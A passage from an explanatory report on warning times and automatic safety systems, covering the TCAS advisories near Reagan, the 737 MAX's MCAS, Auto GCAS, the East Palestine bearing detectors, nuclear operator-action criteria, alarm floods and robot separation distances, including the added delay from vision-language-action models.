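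These figures describe one encounter, and the assumed five-second response is optimistic for a crew in a demanding turn. A crew ordered to climb must also abandon the landing, which has its own risks at a busy airport. Pilots within 10 nautical miles of Reagan already received about 15 TCAS orders a month, many of them probably when they could see each other's aircraft. If a lower limit produced many more, crews might start to ignore them. The NTSB asked the FAA to find out whether lowering the limit would be safe before requiring it.

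More informative advisories carry less risk. Equipment that receives broadcast positions could have announced "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending" 59 s before the collision. In older flight tests, telling pilots about traffic made their visual search eight times as effective. The helicopter was still hard to distinguish from the city at 59 s, but the crew would have known where to look and could have asked the controller about it.

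In the simulations, equipping the helicopter with ACAS Xr, a version of the collision system for helicopters, also cut the risk of a near miss by more than 50%, even with the jet's limit unchanged. But the ACAS Xr standard was unfinished when the NTSB published its report, and no airline was yet using ACAS Xa, although its standard dates from 2018.

### MCAS and the four-second assumption

TCAS does not move the aircraft's controls, so a crew that ignores it keeps flying as before. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved part of the tail without the pilots' approval. Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing's pilot manuals did not explain MCAS before the first crash.

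MCAS was active when the flaps were up and the pilots were flying by hand. If a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees in just over 9 seconds. A pilot could stop it with a switch on the control wheel, but MCAS started again if the sensor still showed too steep an angle 5 seconds after the pilot released the switch.

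The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Boeing judged this acceptable partly because it expected pilots to recognise and correct an unwanted movement of the stabiliser. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, reported that federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. In that time, MCAS would have moved the stabiliser by only about 1.1 degrees. But in one of Boeing's simulator sessions, a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as catastrophic.

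Four seconds is only slightly less than the five that TCAS allows, but a TCAS order specifies the action, whereas a pilot faced with MCAS had to work it out. The pilot had to notice that the stabiliser was moving when it should not, recognise that this was the most important of several problems, and remember to switch off the stabiliser's electric motor with two cut-out switches. The movement also stopped and started, whereas pilots usually trained for a stabiliser that kept moving.

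The first crash was Lion Air flight 610, which went into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Its left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. From take-off, the captain's control column shook, falsely warning of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments disagreed about speed and height. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times over roughly the last six minutes, and neither pilot used the cut-out switches. The captain kept trimming the nose back up, then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed too little. The aircraft dived about a minute after the handover.

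After that crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines to treat the problem as a runaway stabiliser and use the switches. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did so on 10 March 2019, but their plane also crashed, killing 157 people (Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, 2019).

| Time after MCAS first acted | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 0 s | MCAS pushed the nose down for 9 s |
| 12 s | The captain trimmed the nose up slightly |
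| 20 s | MCAS pushed the nose down again |
| 35 s | The first officer called for the cut-out switches |
| 1 min 54 s | The first officer reported that trimming by hand was not working |
| 3 min 11 s | The crew briefly trimmed up with the electric motor, which was on again |
| 3 min 20 s | MCAS pushed the nose down a last time |
| 3 min 44 s | The recording ended |

The crew took 35 s to reach the right step, almost nine times the assumed response time. Each alarm gave them a reason to look at something other than the stabiliser. The control column was shaking and the instruments conflicted from soon after take-off, a "Don't sink" warning came soon after MCAS first acted, and a clacking sound later warned them that they were flying too fast.

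Once the motor was off, the pilots could move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel beside their seats, connected to the tail by cables. The stabiliser was still tilted nose-down, so they were pulling hard on the control column to hold the nose up, which put a load on the stabiliser and made the wheel harder to turn. Speed made it harder still, because air loads rise with the square of speed and are about 85% higher at 340 knots than at 250. Older 737 manuals described a way to relieve the load by letting the nose drop for a moment while turning the wheel, but this loses height, and the aircraft was not far above the ground.

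The cut-out switches therefore stopped MCAS but also took away the easiest way to undo what it had done. If the crew had first trimmed fully nose-up with the electric switches and then cut off the motor, they would probably have kept control. The sequence is short, but it has to be done in the right order, and the crew had learned that MCAS existed only a few months before.

### Whether better-trained crews would have coped

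Langewiesche (2019), in *What Really Brought Down the Boeing 737 Max?*, argued that poor airmanship contributed heavily to the crashes. The best evidence for this is that another crew had the same fault on the same Lion Air aircraft the night before it crashed, used the cut-out switches, trimmed by hand and reached Jakarta. The Ethiopian crew also left the engines at nearly full power, which let the speed build up until the trim wheel was too hard to turn.

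This argument has some official support. When Ethiopia published its final report in 2022, the NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected that the report neglected the crew's performance. The NTSB believed that pilots who followed the existing procedures could have recovered the aircraft. French investigators made similar criticisms.

The NTSB had already explained in September 2019 why this did not excuse the design. Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but without simulating the faulty sensor that would make MCAS move it in flight, so the pilots did not face a shaking column or disagreeing instruments. Three real crews had since faced the full set of alarms, and none had responded as Boeing assumed. The agency recommended that manufacturers allow for the effect of all the alerts a failure can cause, and that cockpits help pilots decide which one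 to deal with first.

The earlier Lion Air flight is also weaker evidence than it looks. A third pilot in the cockpit could watch and think while the other two flew, and the crew needed several minutes to solve the problem. By the NRC's distinction for nuclear plants, their success shows that recovery was feasible, but recovery on an airliner must also be reliable, including for tired crews, new first officers and pilots who have never heard of the system.

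Better training would probably have saved some crews, but it was a poor reason to let MCAS rely on a single sensor. Boeing's redesign, which the FAA approved in November 2020, compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and its force is limited so that a pilot can always counter it with the control column. A crew that takes 35 s to understand a failed sensor no longer has to fight repeated pushes in the meantime.

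### When the pilot can no longer respond

Some fighter pilots crash because they lose consciousness in a hard turn or don't notice that they are getting close to the ground. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot and often comes too late for a distracted one. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began installing on F-16s in 2014, takes control for a few seconds instead.

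It continually calculates the path the jet would follow in a hard recovery and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When the path is about to touch the ground, the system rolls the jet upright and pulls up at about 5 g, then returns control to the pilot. Like automatic emergency braking, it can act later than a warning would have to sound.

A jet diving at 45 degrees and 300 m/s loses roughly 660 m of height in a 5 g pull-out. If the jet first has to warn the pilot, and the pilot takes 2 s to respond, it loses another 420 m. A warning early enough to allow for that delay would often sound during ordinary low flying, when pilots dive towards the ground on purpose.

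The engineers gave false activations more weight than missed rescues. Their rules, in order of priority, were that the system must do no harm, must not get in the pilot's way, and must prevent the crash. It therefore allows the pilot to override it and acts only at almost the last moment, by which time a pilot who is awake and in control would normally have pulled up.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn of more than 8 g, and his F-16 went into a steep dive. An instructor in another jet radioed him to recover, but he could not hear. Auto GCAS pulled the jet out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness during the recovery. By 2021 the system had saved at least ten pilots, according to the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin.

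Such a count is more convincing than most estimates of prevented accidents, because the flight recorder shows where the jet was heading and whether the pilot was reacting. The count does not show how the system would perform in an airliner, which can't roll and pull at 5 g. The ground is also an easier hazard to predict than another aircraft, because it is mapped and doesn't move. Some Airbus autopilots already follow TCAS orders themselves, at a much gentler rate, while the pilots watch and can take over. That removes the delay in following an order, but it would have made no difference in Washington, where TCAS gave no order.

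## Equipment warnings: the overheated wheel bearing at East Palestine, 2023

Machinery often fails slowly enough for people to intervene without hurrying, whereas pilots on a collision course have less than a minute to act. On the evening of 3 February 2023, a wheel bearing on a Norfolk Southern freight train overheated for about 40 minutes before it failed in East Palestine, Ohio, but the crew heard an alarm only roughly one minute before the derailment. Thirty-eight cars derailed, including 11 tank cars carrying hazardous materials. Three of the tank cars broke open and fed a fire, and about 2,100 residents had to leave their homes for five days.

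### How a detector measures a bearing

Each axle of a freight car turns in two roller bearings, one at each end. When a bearing begins to fail, its inner parts rub together, and heat from the friction breaks down the lubricant, which makes the friction worse. Eventually the bearing seizes, the end of the axle overheats and breaks, and the car loses its support.

Railways look for this heat with hot bearing detectors, infrared sensors beside the track that measure the bearings on both sides of a passing train. What matters is how much hotter a bearing is than the air around it. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report* (2024), the difference for a healthy bearing is 20 to 25°F. (A difference of 180°F equals one of 100°C.) In 2023 Norfolk Southern's system sorted the readings like this:

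| Reading | Alert | Who received it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 200°F above the air | Absolute | Train crew by radio, and an analyst |
| 170 to 200°F above the air | Non-critical | Analyst only |
| 115°F hotter than the bearing at the other end of the axle | Non-critical | Analyst only |
| Rising across several detectors, or a sudden jump between two | Non-critical | Analyst only |

The spacing of the detectors matters as much as the threshold. A bearing that reaches 200°F just after it passes one detector will keep heating, with no alarm, until it reaches the next. The shortest warning a crew can count on is therefore

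warning = time from threshold to failure − spacing / speed − time to deliver the alarm

If a bearing fails 30 minutes after reaching the threshold, and a train at 30 mph passes a detector every 15 miles, the crew may get no warning.

### The last three detectors

The train had passed 39 detectors since its journey began. At the eight detectors before Sebring, the bearing on the 23rd car was between 21 and 44°F warmer than the air, which set off no alert. The table shows the readings from the last three detectors.

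| Time | Place | Distance from previous detector | Train speed | Bearing above air |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7:47 p.m. | Sebring | | 32 mph | 38°F |
| 8:13 p.m. | Salem | 10.8 miles | 32 mph | 103°F |
| 8:52 p.m. | East Palestine | 19.2 miles | 44 mph | 253°F |

The 23rd car passed the East Palestine detector at 8:52:45. The alarm came over the crew's radio at 8:53:19, 34 s later. The train's emergency brakes came on automatically at 8:54:23, as they do when a derailment pulls the air line apart, so the crew had at most 64 s to respond.

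The crew probably had much less time. The car derailed about 0.3 miles past the detector, which the train would have covered in about 26 s at 42 mph. That would put the failure slightly before the alarm. The FRA places it afterwards, but its mileposts are rounded to a tenth of a mile, so both accounts are consistent with the bearing failing within seconds of the alarm.

The fault had been visible for much longer. As the train passed through Salem at 8:13, a security camera recorded fire and sparks from the bearing. At 8:46, another camera in New Waterford showed it glowing. The cameras did not belong to Norfolk Southern, and the company could not see the footage. The emergency braking came 41 minutes after the first visible fire, and the crew knew about the problem for only the last minute.

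### Stopping a train almost three kilometres long

The train had 149 cars, measured 2.8 km and weighed nearly 18,000 tons. If firm braking slows such a train at 0.2 m/s², compared with the 7 m/s² a car can manage, it needs 98 s and 970 m to stop from 44 mph (19.7 m/s). The alarm came at most 64 s before the bearing failed, so even if the crew had braked instantly, the train would have stopped at least 34 s too late.

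Braking harder is also risky. A freight train's air brakes engage when the pressure drops in a pipe that runs the length of the train. The drop cannot travel faster than sound, so if it starts at the front, it takes at least 8 s to reach the last car. Meanwhile, the front cars slow and the cars behind push into them, which can force a car off the track, especially one with a failing axle. Engineers can slow a train more gently with dynamic braking, in which the locomotives' motors act as generators.

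The two federal agencies disagree about when the engineer began dynamic braking that night. The FRA writes that the engineer was already slowing for a red signal when the alarm sounded. The NTSB writes in *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* that the crew began to slow after the warning. This difference in timing hardly affects the outcome. The FRA gives the speed at the derailment as 42 mph in one place and 38 mph in another, so the train had lost between 9% and 25% of its kinetic energy since passing the detector.

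Automatic braking would have helped somewhat. If the detector had triggered firm braking at 8:52:45, the train would have slowed to about 29 mph and lost more than half its kinetic energy by the time the crew actually heard the alarm. But it would still have been moving when the bearing failed, and every false alarm would have firmly braked a long train for no reason.

### How much earlier the alarm could have come

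The reading rose by 150°F between Salem and East Palestine, in just under 40 minutes. If it rose steadily, it passed 170°F at about 8:31 and 200°F at about 8:39. The table uses this assumption to estimate when the crew would have heard an alarm if the threshold had been lower or if there had been one more detector.

| Threshold for alerting the crew | Detectors | Warning before the derailment |
| --- | --- | --- |
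| 200°F | As they were | 1 min |
| 170°F | As they were | 1 min |
| 100°F | As they were | 41 min |
| 200°F | One more, halfway from Salem | 1 min |
| 170°F | One more, halfway from Salem | 20 min |
| 200°F | One more, at New Waterford | 8 min |

A threshold of 170°F would not have produced an earlier alert with the existing detectors, because the bearing was far below that temperature at Salem and far above it at East Palestine. If the bearing heated steadily, a detector halfway between them would have measured about 180°F, enough for an absolute alert at 170°F but not at the old threshold. If it heated slowly at first and quickly at the end, the halfway reading would have been lower, possibly below 170°F.

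Fortune (2024) reported that the six largest freight railways had promised to space their detectors 15 miles apart on average and to stop trains for readings above 170°F. Neither promise would have changed this case, because the last three detectors were already 15 miles apart on average (10.8 and 19.2 miles) and the Salem reading was 103°F. An average lets a railway offset a long gap with a short one, but a bearing can fail in the long gap. A 15-mile maximum would have required another detector between Salem and East Palestine.

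Railways could set these distances themselves because no federal rule covered them. The FRA said in July 2024 that it did not regulate trackside detectors, and the NTSB had called for federal standards a month earlier.

A threshold of 100°F would have given the crew plenty of time, but it would also have caused more false alarms. A train of 149 cars has about 1,200 bearings, so 39 detectors take more than 46,000 readings on one journey. If only one reading in 100,000 were falsely high, a train would stop unnecessarily on roughly every second journey.

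### The heat inside the bearing

The readings also understated the danger. The heat starts where the inner parts rub together, but the detector measures the outside of the bearing, which warms up later and loses heat to the passing air. On a winter evening, a surface 103°F warmer than the air is still cooler than boiling water, too cool to have produced the flames that the camera recorded at Salem, so some part of the bearing must have been far hotter.

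NTSB investigators said at a hearing in June 2024 that the Salem detector had not measured the temperature accurately, Fortune reported. Yet after the accident, the FRA, the railway and the manufacturer tested the last three detectors and found that they worked as intended. The weakness was in the detection method, so better maintenance would not have fixed it.

Acoustic detectors avoid this problem because they pick up the noise of a damaged bearing, which does not depend on heat reaching the surface. In 2024 American railways had them in only a few places. An ordinary camera might also have helped at Salem, if its pictures had gone to someone who could stop the train.

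More time to decide does not make up for poor information. Three days after the derailment, Norfolk Southern and its contractors feared that five tank cars of vinyl chloride, which had not broken open in the derailment, would explode. They recommended blowing holes in the cars and burning the contents. The NTSB later concluded that the decision was wrong, although the people who made it had far longer to think than the train crew.

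### The alert that nobody answered

At Salem, the reading was too low to alert the crew, but the jump from 38 to 103°F triggered a non-critical alert in Norfolk Southern's software, code 953, for a sudden rise in bearing temperature. The alert went to a single analyst, who was working a 12-hour shift from home and monitoring detectors across the company's whole network. At about 8:13 the analyst was dealing with three absolute alerts on other trains and did not see it.

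The analyst was right to put the absolute alerts first, but nobody else was there to look at the fourth alert, and the system did not forward it when it went unanswered. The American broadcaster PBS reported that the analyst had no formal breaks and would run to fetch lunch. By June 2024 Norfolk Southern had put two people on duty at a time and was trying to add a third.

A second analyst might have seen the alert, but the railway's procedures did not require the train to stop for it. The analyst had to monitor the bearing, talk to the crew and e-mail the operations centre, with no deadline for any of these steps. PBS reported that under the company's rules a single high reading would have led to no action. The FRA's account makes a stop seem slightly more likely, since a crew that heard about the reading might have decided to stop.

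A different alert, code 853, required an inspection, but only a hot trend across several detectors would trigger it. This bearing went from an ordinary reading to failure with only one detector in between. By the time a second high reading could confirm the first, the axle was about to break. Waiting for confirmation to reduce false alarms makes sense only if the next reading will come early enough to act on.

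A time limit could have compensated for the analyst's workload. If the system had sent any unanswered 953 alert to the train crew after five minutes, the crew would have received it at about 8:18, some 36 minutes before the derailment. That would have required no new detectors or extra staff, though crews would have had to deal with more false alarms.

### How nuclear plants decide whether to rely on a person

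Nuclear engineers have to justify in advance any plan that depends on somebody answering an alarm. In their terms, a safety analysis may take "credit" for a human action, meaning that it may count on the action to prevent harm, only if the operators have enough time:

time available ≥ time required + margin

If operators cannot act in time, the plant needs an automatic system. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* describes how the 1984 edition of an American standard, ANS-58.8, applied this test early in a plant's design. The standard set simple timing requirements, with cautious margins and delays, to decide which safety systems an operator could start by hand. The next edition, ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), also specified times that a design had to meet before designers could count on an operator in the safety analysis.

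The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how a plant validates and tracks these times. A plant can do this by timing its own crews on a simulator. For manual actions after a fire, the NRC asks for timed demonstrations in which staff do as much of the real work as possible.

Engineers can then set an alarm according to how much time the operators need. The NRC describes a reactor whose emergency pumps draw cooling water from a tank. When the tank runs low, the operators must carry out more than ten manual steps, while some valves move automatically, to keep water flowing to the core. The plant's engineers set the low-level alarm to give the operators a certain amount of time after it sounded. For example, if the pumps used 40 m³ a minute and the work took 10 minutes, the alarm would have to sound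 with 600 m³ of usable water left to allow a 5-minute margin.

Railways could use the same method. A gentle stop from 44 mph at 0.1 m/s² takes 3.3 minutes. Broadcasting the alarm takes half a minute and the crew needs about a minute to confirm it, so the total is roughly 5 minutes. The table adds a 5-minute margin and uses the train's average speed after Salem, 29 mph, to calculate how far apart detectors can safely be for a bearing that heats like this one.

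| Threshold | Time from threshold to failure | Greatest spacing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200°F | 15 min | 2.4 miles |
| 170°F | 23 min | 6.3 miles |
| 100°F | 42 min | 15 miles |

By this calculation, detectors 15 miles apart would need a threshold of about 100°F, so the railways' 170°F threshold and 15-mile average spacing are far from guaranteeing enough time for a failure like this one. One bearing is not enough to set a national standard, because others may fail faster or more slowly, and detectors every 2.4 miles would be very expensive.

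### Too many alarms at Milford Haven

A calculation for one alarm can be badly wrong when many sound together. On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven, Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, lists an excessive number of alarms among the causes and says they made the operators' response less effective. The control-room displays also gave no overview of the process, so operators had trouble seeing how one alarm related to another.

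Engineers call this an alarm flood. Suppose a new alarm sounds every 5 s and an operator needs 15 s to read and understand each one. After 10 minutes, 120 alarms have sounded and the operator has dealt with 40. If the operator takes them in order, the next alarm will wait 20 minutes, however urgent it is. A second operator would halve the number of alarms per person, but the backlog would still grow. Far fewer alarms than this delayed the pilots in the 737 MAX crashes.

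Ranking alarms by urgency helps as long as the ranking is right. At 8:13, the Norfolk Southern analyst had only four alerts to deal with, but the system ranked the one from Salem lowest, so anyone working strictly by rank would have reached it last.

At Milford Haven, as at East Palestine, there was also little time left once the equipment broke. A pipe from a drum in the refinery's flare system ruptured and released a cloud of hydrocarbon liquid and vapour, which drifted about 110 m before a heater ignited it. According to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, the explosion came 30 s after the rupture. In that time, an operator would have had to notice the leak among the other alarms, locate it and shut down the heater, which would have stayed hot even after it was shut down.

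The operators had time to act earlier, while the unit was disturbed but the pipe was intact. The Health and Safety Executive criticises attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. A separate controller could automatically shut down three areas that the refinery considered critical, but it did not prevent the rupture. If a rule required operators to shut down when they could no longer keep up with the alarms, they would not have to understand every alarm first. The rule would also cause some expensive shutdowns that turn out to be unnecessary.

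### Whether prediction lengthens the warning

Predictive maintenance uses sensor data to estimate which part will fail, and when, so that mechanics can replace it beforehand. A model for bearings could look for unusual changes in each bearing's readings instead of applying one threshold to all of them. In the last 120 miles before the derailment, this bearing's reading rose by at most 16°F from one detector to the next until the train reached Salem, where it rose by 65°F. A model could also compare the bearing with others on the same train, since the weather and the train's speed affect them all.

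This could lengthen the warning without setting a threshold of 100°F for every bearing. Before Salem, though, there was little sign of the fault in the temperature readings. The Sebring reading of 38°F was lower than five of the eight readings before it in the last 120 miles. A model that used temperature alone would therefore probably have given at most the same 41 minutes as Norfolk Southern's existing alert for sudden jumps. To find the fault hours or days earlier, it would have needed other evidence, such as the bearing's sound.

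Because failures are rare, even an accurate model produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one journey in 10,000 includes a bearing about to fail. A model that detects 90% of those bearings and wrongly flags a bearing on 1% of the other journeys gives about 111 false alarms for each real one. If every alarm stops a train on the main line, dispatchers will soon want to raise the alarm threshold.

A false alarm is less disruptive the earlier it comes. If the model flags a bearing two days ahead, a mechanic can check the prediction by inspecting the bearing at the next yard, without delaying anyone. With 41 minutes left, the crew can still stop the train gently and check the bearing. The overheated bearing was on the 23rd car, less than 500 m behind the front of the train, so the conductor could have walked back to it in about six minutes.

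## Robots working beside people

A worker standing a metre from a robot arm can walk into it in about 0.6 s, too little time for anyone to notice the danger and press a button. Safety engineers therefore do not rely on a person to intervene. The company that installs the robot has to show in advance that the robot will stop before anyone can reach it.

### How far apart a person and a robot must stay

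ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, lets a robot work near people without a fence if it stops before they get too close. The formula for the minimum distance comes from a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, which *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* quotes:

S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

The table applies it to a person walking at 1.6 m/s towards a robot moving towards them at 1 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 s to react and another 0.4 s to stop.

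| Term | What it covers | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sh | The person's movement while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.80 m |
| Sr | The robot's movement before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| Ss | The robot's movement while it brakes steadily | ½ × 1 × 0.4 = 0.20 m |
| C | How far a hand or arm can reach past the sensor's boundary before the sensor detects it | Depends on the sensor |
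| Zd, Zr | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | Depends on the equipment |

The three terms for movement total 1.10 m. This is like a car's stopping distance, except that the person is moving too, and their walking accounts for most of the total.

For a light curtain, a row of beams that detects objects crossing it, the extra distance C in millimetres is 8 × (d − 14), where d is the thickness of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. A curtain that can detect a finger 14 mm thick needs no extra distance, and one with a d of 30 mm needs another 128 mm.

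The result depends heavily on how fast the designer expects people to move. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes a top speed of 0.8 m/s because the workspace was small. With the paper's other values for a small arm (0.08 s to react, 0.15 s to stop and 0.12 m of allowances), the formula gives about 0.35 m. At 1.6 m/s, the standard figure for walking, it gives 0.53 m. Neither distance covers someone who runs or trips.

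*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* groups the moving terms by time instead:

moving terms = (robot speed + person's speed) × reaction time + (½ robot speed + person's speed) × stopping time

In this version, if computing adds 0.3 s to the reaction time, the person and the robot approach each other at the full 2.6 m/s for that much longer, and the moving terms rise by 0.78 m, from 1.10 m to 1.88 m. An extra 0.3 s of braking would add 0.63 m, because the robot is slowing down during that time.

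A slower robot needs less room. At 0.5 m/s, the same robot stops in 0.2 s and the moving terms fall to 0.58 m. Many installations therefore slow the robot before stopping it. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors two zones around the robot, which slows steadily as a person crosses the outer zone and stops when they enter the inner one.

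Fixed stop zones have to be large enough for the robot's fastest movement, so they stop it even when it is moving slowly. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a system that recalculates the stop zone around each part of the arm every 0.1 s. Production took 11% longer than it would have without safety interventions, but less time than with a conventional system that adjusts the robot's speed according to its distance from people. The calculation must allow for the 0.1 s between updates, because a person can walk 16 cm in that time.

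In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) blame many unnecessary robot stops on the assumption that people keep walking at a constant speed. Their controller also measures whether the person is speeding up or slowing down. This could prevent an unnecessary stop when someone is about to halt, but a person who has slowed down can speed up again.

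### What the 2025 edition changed

ISO/TS 15066 was only a supplement to the 2011 edition of ISO 10218. According to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, the 2025 edition absorbed most of it and made its formula for the minimum distance between robot and person binding. Manufacturers and installers must also document the response times of their safety functions, which the formula depends on.

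The new edition no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". An arm that is safe with a soft gripper may be dangerous with a blade, so the standard treats collaboration as a property of the whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the program. Robots may still work within touching distance of people if they limit the force of any contact. The standard lists force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body, and installers must measure the contact forces. Hartmann and colleagues expect distance monitoring to remain better for faster work.

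The 2011 edition required only a few safety functions, while the new one requires more than 20, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. Two of the additions limit how long a robot takes to stop and how far it travels while stopping. If a robot lacks these functions, the manufacturer must measure the robot's stopping time and distance at 33%, 66% and 100% of its maximum speed, load and reach.

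A robot arm is harder to stop when it is stretched out. At the same joint speed, a load 1 m from the joint has four times the kinetic energy of the same load at 0.5 m.

### Heavy loads and worn brakes

If the braking force stays the same, stopping time rises in proportion to the moving mass. It also rises as the brakes weaken. The table shows how much these two effects add to the distance in the earlier example.

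| Condition | Stopping time | Moving terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As installed | 0.40 s | 1.10 m |
| Load adds 25% to the moving mass | 0.50 s | 1.31 m |
| Brakes have lost a third of their force | 0.60 s | 1.52 m |
| Both | 0.75 s | 1.84 m |

If the installer set the distance at 1.10 m and the brakes later lost a third of their force, the robot would still be moving at about 0.4 m/s when the person reached it, not counting the allowances for reach and error. Downward movements are worse, because the brakes also have to work against gravity.

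The laser scanner cannot detect this problem because it measures the person's position, not the robot's braking. Someone has to remeasure the stopping time at regular intervals and whenever the robot gets a heavier tool, a faster program or new brakes. In this example, every extra 0.05 s of stopping time requires another 10 cm of distance.

Many robots normally use their motors to slow down, and use mechanical brakes mainly to hold still or to stop when the power fails. A test of an ordinary stop can miss a worn brake, so the checks should also include stopping the robot by cutting its power. The new limits on stopping time help if the robot slows down for a heavy load, but they may give false confidence if someone has entered the wrong weight for the load.

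### Why large learned models add delay

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, which are neural networks, often with billions of parameters, that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) point out in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* that faster methods can reduce the number of times the computer runs the network for each output, but it must still run the whole network at least once.

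A robot arm typically needs a new command every 20 ms. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) reports that π0, a well-known model from the company Physical Intelligence, takes 76 ms to run on a powerful consumer graphics card. Xiaomi's model takes 80 ms on the same card, according to *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026). In *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Agouzoul (2026) measured 405 ms for a much smaller model, SmolVLA, on an older card. The table shows how much closer a person and a robot get during such delays when they approach each other at 2.6 m/s.

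| Model and computer | Delay | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| π0, data-centre chip beside the robot (estimate) | 3 ms | 0.01 m |
| π0, computer on board the robot (estimate) | 53 ms | 0.14 m |
| π0, consumer graphics card | 76 ms | 0.20 m |
| π0, distant server over a slow mobile connection (estimate) | 273 ms | 0.71 m |
| OpenVLA, data-centre chip | 321 ms | 0.83 m |
| SmolVLA, older graphics card | 405 ms | 1.05 m |

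The estimates, which Agouzoul took from another group's calculations, are probably optimistic. The estimate for π0 on the consumer card is 31 ms, less than half the reported 76 ms.

### Moving while the model computes

The models produce movements in batches to avoid waiting for every command. A later version of π0 generates 50 movements, enough for one second. The robot usually carries out 25 of them, then pauses while the model computes the next batch. This keeps the arm moving for longer, but for half a second it follows a plan made from an old picture, and a person can walk 0.8 m in that time.

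The robot can avoid the pause by computing the next batch while it carries out the current one. But the two batches may not fit together. If the old plan was to pass over an obstacle and the new one is to pass under it, the arm jerks when it switches. Black and colleagues keep the movements the robot will make during the computation unchanged, and have the model generate the rest of the new batch to continue from them.

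The tests used two-armed robots in 480 trials of six tasks, such as folding shirts and lighting a candle with a match. Robots using this approach worked as quickly and successfully with an extra 200 ms of delay as without it. Robots that paused between batches got steadily slower as the delay grew. A third approach, averaging the old and new plans, made the arms shake so much with an extra 100 ms of delay that their protective stop cut in.

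These tasks did not involve people stepping in front of the robot. With the extra 200 ms of delay, about 0.32 s of movement was already fixed each time the model started processing a new image, and a person and a robot could come 0.83 m closer in that time. A method can therefore perform its tasks well despite delay and still respond late to a person.

Agouzoul compared this method with three others on simulated tasks for a robot arm. The table shows how often the arm succeeded without delay and with a delay of 20 commands, which would be 0.4 s if each command took 20 ms.

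| Method | No delay | Delay of 20 commands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 61% | 10 to 12% |
| Fixing the next movements (Black and colleagues) | 75% | 20% |
| Training the model to continue from fixed movements | 57 to 60% | 25 to 33% |
| Predicting the robot's own position | 57 to 61% | 49 to 56% |
| Correcting each movement with a small, fast network | 70% | 58% |

Black and colleagues' method did far worse in Agouzoul's tests than in their own. Agouzoul used a different model and longer delays, and most of the real-robot tasks let the robot try again after a mistake. *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) also found that this method and similar ones performed much worse at long delays, so the good results from the real robots may not carry over to slower systems.

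*VLASH* (2025) predicts the robot's own position by adding the movements already under way to the last known position, so the model plans from where the arm will be. Agouzoul's test gave VLASH the true future position, which a real robot wouldn't have, so its score in that test is an upper limit. VLASH also cannot predict where a person will be, because it still relies on an old camera image.

The small correcting network is more promising for that purpose because it gets a new image for every command and takes only about 7 ms. But Agouzoul tested how well it completed tasks, which doesn't show that it would avoid a person.

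Other designs pair a slow model that interprets the scene with a fast one that controls the arm. In *Acting While Understanding* (2026), the fast model makes a new plan at every step from the robot's current position, its recent movements and the latest finished interpretation. This lets it correct the arm quickly. But if a person steps in while the slow model is still working, the fast model may not respond until the new interpretation is ready. Black and colleagues also note that the fast model has to be small, which limits what it can do.

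### A separate, simpler stop

None of these methods needs to protect people if a separate system can stop the robot. A laser scanner or light curtain can send its signal to a safety controller that does not use the learned model's output. The model's computing time and recognition errors then do not delay the stop. In the example with 0.3 s of extra computing, the required distance falls from 1.88 m back to 1.10 m.

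The drawback of a simple sensor is that it also stops the robot for a trolley or another robot. A neural network that recognises people could prevent some of these stops, but the safety calculation would then have to include its delay and its mistakes. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that designers must use the longest time the software can take, not the average. In Agouzoul's measurements on a single computer, SmolVLA with Black and colleagues' method took 470 ms on average, but one run in 20 took about 489 ms or more. Times would probably vary much more over a network connection.

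It therefore seems best to let the learned model slow the robot early when it detects a person, and leave the final stop to the simpler system. A mistake by the model would then waste some production time, but the protective distance would not depend on the model.

### Who can reach the emergency-stop button

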